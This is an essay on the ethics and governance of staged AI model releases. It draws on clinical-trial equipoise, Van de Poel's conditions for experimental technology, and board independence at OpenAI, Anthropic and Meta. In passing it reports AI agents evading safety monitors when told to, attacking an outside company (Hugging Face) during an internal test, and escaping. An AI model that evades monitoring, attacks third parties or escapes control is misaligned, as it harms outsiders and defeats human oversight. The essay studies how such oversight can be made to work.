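The legal scholar Charles Fried brought the idea into research ethics in 1974. On the usual reading, he requires the individual doctor to be unsure which treatment is better. A doctor who prefers one treatment owes the patient that treatment and can't assign treatment at random.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that requiring the evidence to balance exactly would make almost any trial impossible. A hunch would be enough to upset the balance, and so would the result from the first pair of patients, which counts as much in the final statistics as the result from the last pair. Freedman did not think a monitoring board could solve this problem by withholding the results from the doctors, because doctors have a duty to find out what matters for a patient's treatment. Agreeing not to look at the results is like failing to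 ring the laboratory about a test.

Freedman proposed that the uncertainty should be the expert community's instead, and called this clinical equipoise. It exists when competent doctors honestly disagree about which treatment is better, and each side accepts that the other has some evidence. The trial must also be likely to settle the disagreement.

Under this standard, a doctor who firmly prefers one treatment may still enrol patients, since it is largely chance that a patient sees this doctor and not an equally competent one with the opposite view. The doctor should tell patients about the preference if it rests on more than a hunch. The trial can continue while the results favour one treatment, but it has to stop once no open-minded doctor who knew the results would still choose the other. Only people who have seen the results can judge that, so where a trial has a monitoring board, the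 board decides when equipoise has ended. Freedman's standard also rules out trials of quack remedies that no expert supports, and trials so artificial that their results would not change what doctors do.

### Whether researchers have a doctor's duties

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected the whole requirement in *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003). They reasoned that an activity's goal determines its ethical standards, as *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* explains. In their view, research needs its own standards because doctors try to do what is best for their current patient, while researchers seek knowledge to help future patients.

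*Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007) adds that no good doctor would choose a patient's medicine by tossing a coin and then avoid finding out which one the patient got. Randomised, blinded trials require both, so if researchers had a doctor's duties, such trials would be wrong however uncertain the experts were.

Miller and Brody also think Freedman's supporters confuse having an open question with giving nobody an inferior treatment. A placebo trial of a new antidepressant has an open question, because nobody knows whether the drug works, but the placebo group goes without drugs that do work. They would allow some trials like this as long as they don't exploit the participants. Among other things, the study must be worth doing and well designed, an independent body must review it, the risks must not be excessive, and participants must give informed consent.

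Paul Miller and Charles Weijer (2003), in *Rehabilitating Equipoise*, defend equipoise by using its two versions for different decisions. An ethics committee can use Freedman's version to decide whether to approve a trial, and a doctor can use Fried's to decide whether enrolling a particular patient is compatible with their duties to that patient. The division is sensible, but it brings back the fragility that Freedman complained of, because any doctor who preferred one treatment would again have to keep patients out of the trial.

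Freedman's own position contains a better answer to the point about tossing a coin. On his view, the profession's consensus determines what counts as good medicine. Where there is no consensus, either treatment is good medicine, so leaving the choice to chance breaks no duty. That seems right for two established treatments with rival supporters, but it does not justify the placebo trial, which needs something like Miller and Brody's argument.

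### Consent in a public rollout

An AI developer is not its users' doctor, so the part of this dispute about doctors' duties to patients doesn't apply here. But a typical rollout falls short on either view. Freedman requires a study that can settle the disagreement among experts, and a release without a control group often can't. Miller and Brody rely heavily on informed consent and independent review, and most rollouts have neither.

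A trial has few participants, who have agreed to take part and can leave, and investigators check on them. Chatbot users only accept terms of service, and usually nobody checks on them. They can stop using the product, although an employee whose company adopts it may not be free to refuse. People who never use the model cannot opt out of its effects. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests and could not have left them.

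Academic researchers have been criticized for experiments much smaller than an AI deployment. A University of Zurich team drew international outcry by running AI accounts on Reddit that tried to change users' minds without telling them. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) cites the case as evidence that existing oversight no longer fits experiments on social media. A company that releases a persuasive chatbot to the same people usually doesn't need an ethics committee's approval. The chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine, but people who read what it writes for others may not know a machine wrote it.

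Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, gives three reasons why asking everyone for consent would not work. Nobody can identify everyone whom a new technology might affect. Even if somebody could, each person would have a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. And the information needed for informed consent may not exist, because nobody knows the risks yet. Van de Poel would replace individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body and add safeguards to stop the majority from sacrificing a minority.

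### Sixteen conditions and one release

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to know its risks and benefits. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. People may also have experience of one of a technology's risks but not another. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but have hardly begun to learn about storing the waste for 10,000 years. Van de Poel derived sixteen conditions for experimental technologies from the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American rules for research on people. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applied them to AI at work.

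GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a hard test of the conditions. It was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The verdicts in the table are matters of judgement, but the facts come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

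| Condition | Did the release meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | **Partly:** OpenAI tested the model heavily and used it internally, but nobody outside had reproduced its results at launch |
| 2. Monitoring that takes account of privacy | **Partly:** monitors cover all work in which the model uses tools, but it can sometimes evade them when told to |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | **Mostly:** the model runs on servers that OpenAI can control, and safety systems can interrupt suspicious work |
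| 4. Containment of risks | **Mostly:** the model refuses to write sample exploits, and an administrator must switch it on for a large business |
| 5. Deliberate, gradual scaling up | **Partly:** selected organisations went first, but subscribers were due to follow within days |
| 6. Flexibility, without lock-in | **Partly:** OpenAI can replace the model, but customers may come to depend on it |
| 7. No damage to society's resilience | **Unclear:** businesses got early access to fix weaknesses, but attackers could use the same abilities |
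| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | **Yes:** it can help with cyber-defence, science and office work |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | **Partly:** staff can stop internal work, but responsibilities outside the company are unclear |
| 10. Information for the people affected | **Partly:** OpenAI published the main risks, but bystanders had little reason to read about them |
| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | **No:** federal testing is voluntary and is not approval |
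| 12. Influence for the people affected | **No:** they could complain, but had no formal say |
| 13. Freedom to withdraw | **Users only** |
| 14. Protection of vulnerable people | **Partly:** under-18s get stricter limits, while vulnerable adults depend more on the model noticing signs of trouble |
| 15. Fair distribution of risks and benefits | **Doubtful:** paying customers benefit most, but an attack could hit anyone |
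| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | **Partly:** OpenAI can withdraw the model but can't undo a theft of data, and victims might have to sue |

OpenAI did best on the conditions that limit harm and worst on those about who decides and who bears the risk, which no developer can meet alone. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's safety monitoring uses a substantial extra 20% of computing power. Van de Poel does not intend the conditions as a checklist, and other moral reasons can outweigh any of them. Still, a developer that lacks public approval has more reason to be strict about the other conditions.

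Gradual scaling up would have been the easiest condition to improve. A gap of days is long enough to notice a crash or a flood of complaints, but not growing dependence or a rise in rare events. By 29 September OpenAI had also used the model to power always-on agents called dots, a new use for which experience with ordinary chat is a limited guide. The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, had even less staging across products. It reached ChatGPT Work, Codex and the developer API at the same time in November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

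### Disagreement among experts, or lack of measurement

Experts disagree widely about AI risk. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could soon take over much of the internet, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a normal technology. If honest disagreement among experts can justify a trial, perhaps it can also justify a rollout.

The comparison with Freedman's doctors fails for most of this disagreement. They disagree about two treatments for a defined group of patients, and a trial can show which side is right. Amodei and the Princeton researchers disagree mainly about what future models will do and how well society will cope, and no result from the next stage of a rollout would settle that. The comparison does hold for some narrower questions, such as whether a new version gives suicidal users more unsafe replies than the old one. Experts might honestly disagree about that, and a randomised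 trial could show who is right.

Freedman also warned that "we do not know" can mislead patients, who may think that no evidence leans either way when the doctor means that no controlled study has yet reached statistical significance. With AI, the phrase can also mean that nobody has looked. For example, before OpenAI began searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, the absence of such findings would not have been reassuring. A board that hears there is no evidence of harm should ask which study could have found the harm, and how large a harm that study would have missed. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

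### Average benefit and rare catastrophe

Wider use of a model reduces uncertainty about its average effect, provided that someone compares its users with a suitable group. It does not reduce uncertainty about a rare catastrophe in the same way. Because such a catastrophe would affect everyone at once, a billion satisfied users of one model are closer to one observation than to a billion.

Suppose a company has released 20 models without a catastrophe. If the releases were independent and equally risky, this record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 14% per release. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. Newer models are also more capable, so the earlier ones are a poor guide. A board therefore has to judge catastrophic risk mostly from tests of what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, rather than from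 a good record with ordinary users.

These tests give uncertain estimates, so someone has to decide which figure to compare with the permitted limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a developer could use either the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval. Suppose a model seems to raise an attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points, with an interval from 0 to 20, and the limit is 10. The model passes if the developer uses the average and fails if it uses the upper end. Using the upper end gives the developer a reason to run a more precise test instead of benefiting from a vague one. The paper also suggests that regulators could forbid certain uses when the risk estimates are very uncertain, even before the risk reaches a critical level.

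### A rule for continuing

Let B be the net benefit of continuing if the model is harmless, H the net loss if it is harmful, and p the probability that it is harmful. Continuing is better than stopping on average when the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − p) × B > p × H, which is the same as p < B / (B + H)

If H is nine times B, the developer should continue while the probability of harm is below 10%. The earlier example of a board that might stop too often had the same threshold, with B at 10 and H at 90.

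The rule compares continuing with stopping for good, but a board can often wait and learn more. Suppose B is 10, H is 90 and the probability of harm is 8%. Continuing is worth 2 units on average (0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90), so the rule allows it. But if a month's delay reduces the benefit by 1 unit and lets the board find out whether the model is harmful, waiting is worth about 8.3 units. If the board would detect only half of harmful models in that month, waiting is still worth about 4.7. A board can therefore be right to pause a stage even when it thinks the model is probably safe.

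The rule also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. Suppose users gain 10 units if the model is harmless, bystanders lose 90 if it is harmful, and the probability of harm is 5%. Users can expect to gain 9.5 units and bystanders to lose 4.5, so the rule allows the release, although the bystanders get nothing in return. In many trials, by contrast, participants who risk harm may also benefit from the treatment and have agreed to the risk. Compensating bystanders who are harmed could make the release fairer, except to those who die.

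*RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when an AI system should act alone, warns that a company that counts only its own refunds, fines and legal costs leaves out harm to users and third parties. It proposes counting damage to everyone and treating some harms as limits that no benefit can justify crossing. Averages can also hide harm to one group. If a model fails 5.5% of the time for a tenth of its users and 0.5% of the time for the rest, its overall failure rate is only 1%.

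The rule is unusable when nobody can put an upper bound on H. If the possible loss is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1%. If it is a million times the benefit, the threshold is about one in a million, and nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely. As H grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero and the rule forbids every release, however useful. Someone could use the same reasoning to forbid a halt, by arguing that it might leave defenders without the tool they need to prevent a catastrophe. For this kind of harm, a fixed limit is more workable, such as forbidding release until outside testers have tried and failed to break the safeguards. Van de Poel avoids weighing risks against benefits because doing so requires fairly accurate knowledge of both.

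Even where the rule works, a company can choose numbers that give the answer it wants. If the probability of harm is 5%, a company that puts H at nine times B may continue, while a company that puts H at thirty times B has a threshold of 3.2% and must stop. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, deals with this by having the company declare its figures and decision rule before it reads the results.

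### Who should have to prove what

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer creates the risk, profits from it and knows the most about it, while many of the people exposed never agreed to it. If a board had to prove harm before it could pause a release, the developers that ran the fewest tests would often face the least evidence of harm.

The argument for continuing is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model is safe, because use always brings surprises. A developer that had to prove safety could never release such a model, and people would lose its benefits and the knowledge that comes only from using it.

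The burden of proof should therefore grow with the number of people exposed and the difficulty of undoing the harm. During internal use and trusted testing, a developer should have to show that it can contain the model and that the testers know the risks, but not that the model is harmless. Before limited access, it should also show that it has looked for the harms named in the stopping rules and can withdraw the model. Before general access, it should show that the upper end of its estimate for each of those harms is below the limit. A board that wants to hold the release because of some other harm should have to produce evidence, since otherwise it could always ask for another test. Publishing the weights calls for the strictest proof, because the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards.

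The board should have to give evidence before it withdraws a model that people already rely on, because withdrawing it can itself hurt them, though early signs can be enough for a short halt.

Dangerous abilities are an exception to this gradual increase. When a model could attack outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did during an internal test, the developer should bear the burden from the first day of internal use.

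## Whether a board can stay independent of commercial pressure

The developer loses money whenever the board stops a release. It can respond by openly ignoring the board, or by weakening it in less visible ways, such as choosing agreeable members or telling them too little.

### Where independence is won or lost

The table lists seven points at which a company could gain influence over a board, and how drug trials usually deal with each.

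| Question | In a drug trial | How a company could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | Generally the sponsor | Pick people who are unlikely to object |
| Who pays them? | The sponsor | Make the work lucrative enough that they want to keep it |
| Who informs them? | A statistician who works apart from the sponsor's team | Leave out awkward results |
| Who does their staff work? | The same statistician | Send more material than part-time members can read |
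| Who can dismiss them? | The question seldom arises, because the board disbands when the trial ends | Replace members after an unwelcome decision |
| Who can override them? | The sponsor, though it seldom does | Treat an order as advice |
| Does anyone publish their decisions? | Usually, once the trial is over | Keep them secret indefinitely |

The way a clinical trial board's members are appointed and paid does little to protect its independence, but ethics committees and regulators make its advice hard to ignore. An AI board usually lacks this support, so who appoints and pays its members matters more.

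NASA is stricter about software whose failure could kill astronauts. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how a separate team, with its own managers and budget, checks this software. Each kind of separation covers a weakness in the others. For example, a team with its own budget can still lose its independence if the developers' manager decides its members' promotions.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

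In November 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal power than any trial board. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and OpenAI had said that its independent directors held no shares. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

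The two sides still disagree about why the board dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that he had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. OpenAI points to a review by an outside law firm, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety and found that Altman's conduct had not required it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because directors can't judge safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them.

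The episode shows that a board can have every legal power it needs and still lose to employees who can quit. It is weaker evidence about halting a release, because delaying one model by a month threatens employees' jobs and savings much less than dismissing a popular chief executive did. The board also gave almost no reasons, so employees had little to weigh against their own interests. A board that halted a model under a published rule could at least point to the result that triggered the halt.

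### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Six months later, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman and three other directors, to advise its board. That September it became an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left the committee around the same time.

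The committee gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

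- The committee belongs to the foundation, and can require safety measures up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

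The committee has real pause authority and seems to have used it. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for information had held up a model. He reported no pushback, which could mean that the company respects the committee or that the delays were too short to cost much. Nobody has published which models were delayed or for how long.

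The committee has more discretion than a trial board, partly because it has fewer written rules to follow. As of early September 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous abilities, was 17 months old and did not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. It also set out no safeguards for models at the Critical level, as Not For Private Gain points out, although OpenAI had already classified GPT-6 Astra at that level. The company had said in August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. The committee therefore has to judge whether safeguards are good enough while the company is still developing them.

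Nine of the foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company. Kolter was the only exception until 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to both its board and the committee. Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The committee had four members in late 2025, including Kolter. If the other three are still there, members who sit on both boards outnumber Kolter and Christiano by three to two.

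Christiano's views suggest that OpenAI was not just looking for a board member who would agree with it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Christiano also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models and, to avoid a conflict of interest, will take no part in its work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations. Few people understand these models well, so a board may often have to choose between expertise and distance from the industry. In this case, the government has lost some of the expertise that the committee gained.

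The foundation owns about 26% of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. If a halt lowered the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it said in March it would spend over the following year. So even a director who serves only the charity has a reason to worry about the share price. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

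Some directors also have business interests of their own. *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence from the Musk case that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. D'Angelo was one of the safety committee's first members. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are large customers of OpenAI. This doesn't show that anyone made a bad decision about safety, but the organizers of a clinical trial would normally try to keep people with such interests off its monitoring board.

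The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs staff to help them oversee the company, although it has hired grantmaking staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". If the committee has no equivalent of a trial board's statistician, it depends on analyses by the people it is supposed to oversee.

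OpenAI recently split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a fair defence of the change. Warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, and analysts who sit with the engineers understand the systems better. But the committee probably now gets more of its evidence from teams whose managers want to launch. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face.

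**Dismissal and override.** Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a deputy decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can then intervene. Its right to intervene comes from a contract that OpenAI has not published. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general define safety and security issues to include all decisions by the committee's members. That definition seems broad, but OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it must bring to the committee. The foundation's board can presumably replace the members, and nine of the board's 11 directors also answer to the company's shareholders. OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and critics want it to confirm that the committee's rights will survive the sale.

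The committee does have something like a regulator behind it. In November 2026 California sued the company and the foundation over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. No court has tested these claims yet. But the foundation's directors now know that the office that approved their structure is willing to sue, which gives them a financial reason to support the committee as well as one to restrain it.

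### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A committee without staff needs employees willing to tell it what is wrong. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

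The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement.

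Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. A company that builds dangerous technology needs to control sensitive information, and some of what an evaluator sees could help an attacker. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees, because staff who don't know exactly what is allowed will say less than they could. Five weeks later OpenAI announced a pilot scheme of embedded evaluators that includes METR, and the protocol in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers the evaluators' discussions with employees. Clear rules of this kind should help.

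A monitoring board could give employees a protected way to contact it and review the dismissal of anyone who had used that channel. It could examine the confidential evidence and say whether the company had applied its rules fairly. Board members would also need protection from dismissal, because the company could otherwise dismiss them unfairly too.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, but it has no power over models. The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining three directors.

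Anthropic's founders get their votes from a single share held through a jointly owned company, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing control. Public shareholders therefore have almost no means of forcing the company to hurry. This protects Anthropic from one kind of commercial pressure, but the arrangement depends heavily on the character of about a dozen people. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

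The trust looks stronger than OpenAI's committee on dismissal and pay. The trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic's stock directly. Their power has no end date, and the company can amend the arrangement only with the agreement of several parties.

The trust is a much weaker way to halt a release. It can replace directors, who can in principle overrule or replace the chief executive, but each of these steps takes time, and a staged release may reach its next stage within days. Frazier found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If the question did reach the board and the founders' three directors voted to proceed, a halt would need the votes of all four of the trust's directors. The trust already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The trustees may have agreed with that decision,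 but it shows that the power to appoint directors doesn't bind the company as a rule it can't change would.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has the most generous guarantees of independence of the three company bodies. Meta, then called Facebook, created it to review decisions about what people may post, and it began taking cases in 2020. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for it and added $150 million in 2022. Under the board's charter, trustees may dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member voted. The board publishes its decisions with reasons, and the company must obey its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law.

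In May 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. But it ruled that the company could not make the suspension indefinite, because its rules included no such penalty, and gave it six months to choose another. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. Few corporate boards have publicly told a company that it broke its own rules on a matter that important.

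In the same case, the board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven of them, including some about whether the design of its platform had amplified Trump's posts. Even an independent board sees only what the company gives it unless it has a right to demand evidence.

The board's greatest limitation is that its rulings bind Meta only on particular posts, while its recommendations on the policies that decide millions of others are advisory. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights, but it had no power to overrule them.

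An AI company could easily copy this arrangement by letting a well-funded board rule on individual harmful replies while the company keeps every decision about which model to release. Such a board would score well on the questions in the table but have almost no effect on a rollout. A charter for an AI board should therefore begin by listing the decisions that the company can't make without the board.

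### Bank supervision and the unused top rung

Bank supervisors have to stay independent of companies far richer than they are. Public funding or an industry-wide levy helps, because supervisors can then anger a bank without losing their salaries.

A levy is not enough to keep a supervisor independent if companies can choose who supervises them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some American lenders could change regulator by changing the type of licence they held. One regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by fees from the lenders it oversaw, and the largest, Washington Mutual, supplied 12–15% of its income. The office was notably lenient with Washington Mutual, which became the biggest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office. The pooled fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for AI supervisors would let a single laboratory supply up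 to 20%, more than Washington Mutual's share. The rule against companies choosing their own supervisor probably matters more than the exact percentage.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a range of supervisory powers, the most severe of which is withdrawing a bank's licence. Supervisors use the lesser powers a thousand times for every licence they withdraw, but those powers depend on the power to withdraw a licence, since a warning has little force if the bank knows that no order will ever follow.

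The Swiss regulator, FINMA, never used its strongest power against Credit Suisse, and the threat of it seems to have lost its force. FINMA later reported that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that needed action. After the bank collapsed, FINMA asked lawmakers for stronger powers, including the power to impose fines.

FINMA's hesitation is understandable, because withdrawing the licence of a bank that size could have started the panic that FINMA wanted to prevent. A board that oversees a chatbot with a billion users would face a milder form of this problem, since suddenly withdrawing the chatbot would also do harm. If the board's only real power is to withdraw the model from everyone, the board may never use that power.

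A board is more likely to act if it also has milder powers. It could, for example, ask a question that the developer must answer within two days, or hold the next stage for a week. OpenAI's committee seems to have something like this range of powers, since its requests for information have delayed models without a formal order. The board should also practise using its strongest power. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and suggest testing it under independent observation. A developer could rehearse a full withdrawal on a small group of users, which would also show whether its fallback works.

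### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Trial boards meet in private for good reasons. If doctors heard that one treatment was slightly ahead after 50 patients, some would stop enrolling people, and the trial might never show whether the lead was real. Board members can also change their minds more easily when outsiders aren't watching.

That secrecy ends with the trial. The investigators publish the results for each group, along with the interim analyses and the stopping rule, so readers can check whether the board should have acted sooner. If a trial stops early, everyone involved learns of it at once. An AI board's work has no such end, because another model is always on the way, so its deliberations can stay secret indefinitely unless someone sets a date for disclosure.

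OpenAI's committee shows how little outsiders can learn about a board's decisions. In late 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that Kolter had declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, the public learned of the two formal requests only because Musk had sued and Kolter had to testify.

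Even a published count of delays would be hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a committee reviews 20 releases. A strict committee delays 80% of the releases that should be delayed, a compliant one delays only 10% of them, and neither delays any others. The table shows how many delays each would order on average.

| Releases that deserve a delay | Strict committee | Compliant committee |
|---|---|---|
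| 2 of 20 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 of 20 | 8 | 1 |

Two delays would be a good sign in the first row and a bad one in the second. To tell which row applies, outsiders need to know how many models the committee reviewed and what it found wrong with them. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, before any stop was necessary. This number would include the informal delays Kolter described, which a count of formal orders leaves out. It would also give a board less reason to order an unnecessary halt just to show that it was paying attention.

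A board could publish a record of its reviews without revealing anything dangerous. Within a month of each release decision, it could state what it had reviewed, whether it had asked for changes, whether the developer had made them, and whether anyone had overridden the board. It could withhold the details of an unfixed weakness for a set period and say that it had done so. Members' individual arguments could stay private.

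OpenAI could start with the annual report on its mission that its agreements with the attorneys general require, the first of which was due around the end of October 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover when the committee had delayed or halted releases, what staff and money the committee had, and when it had learned of the agents' escapes. Christiano wrote on joining the committee that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders so far have little evidence of this kind about the committee itself.
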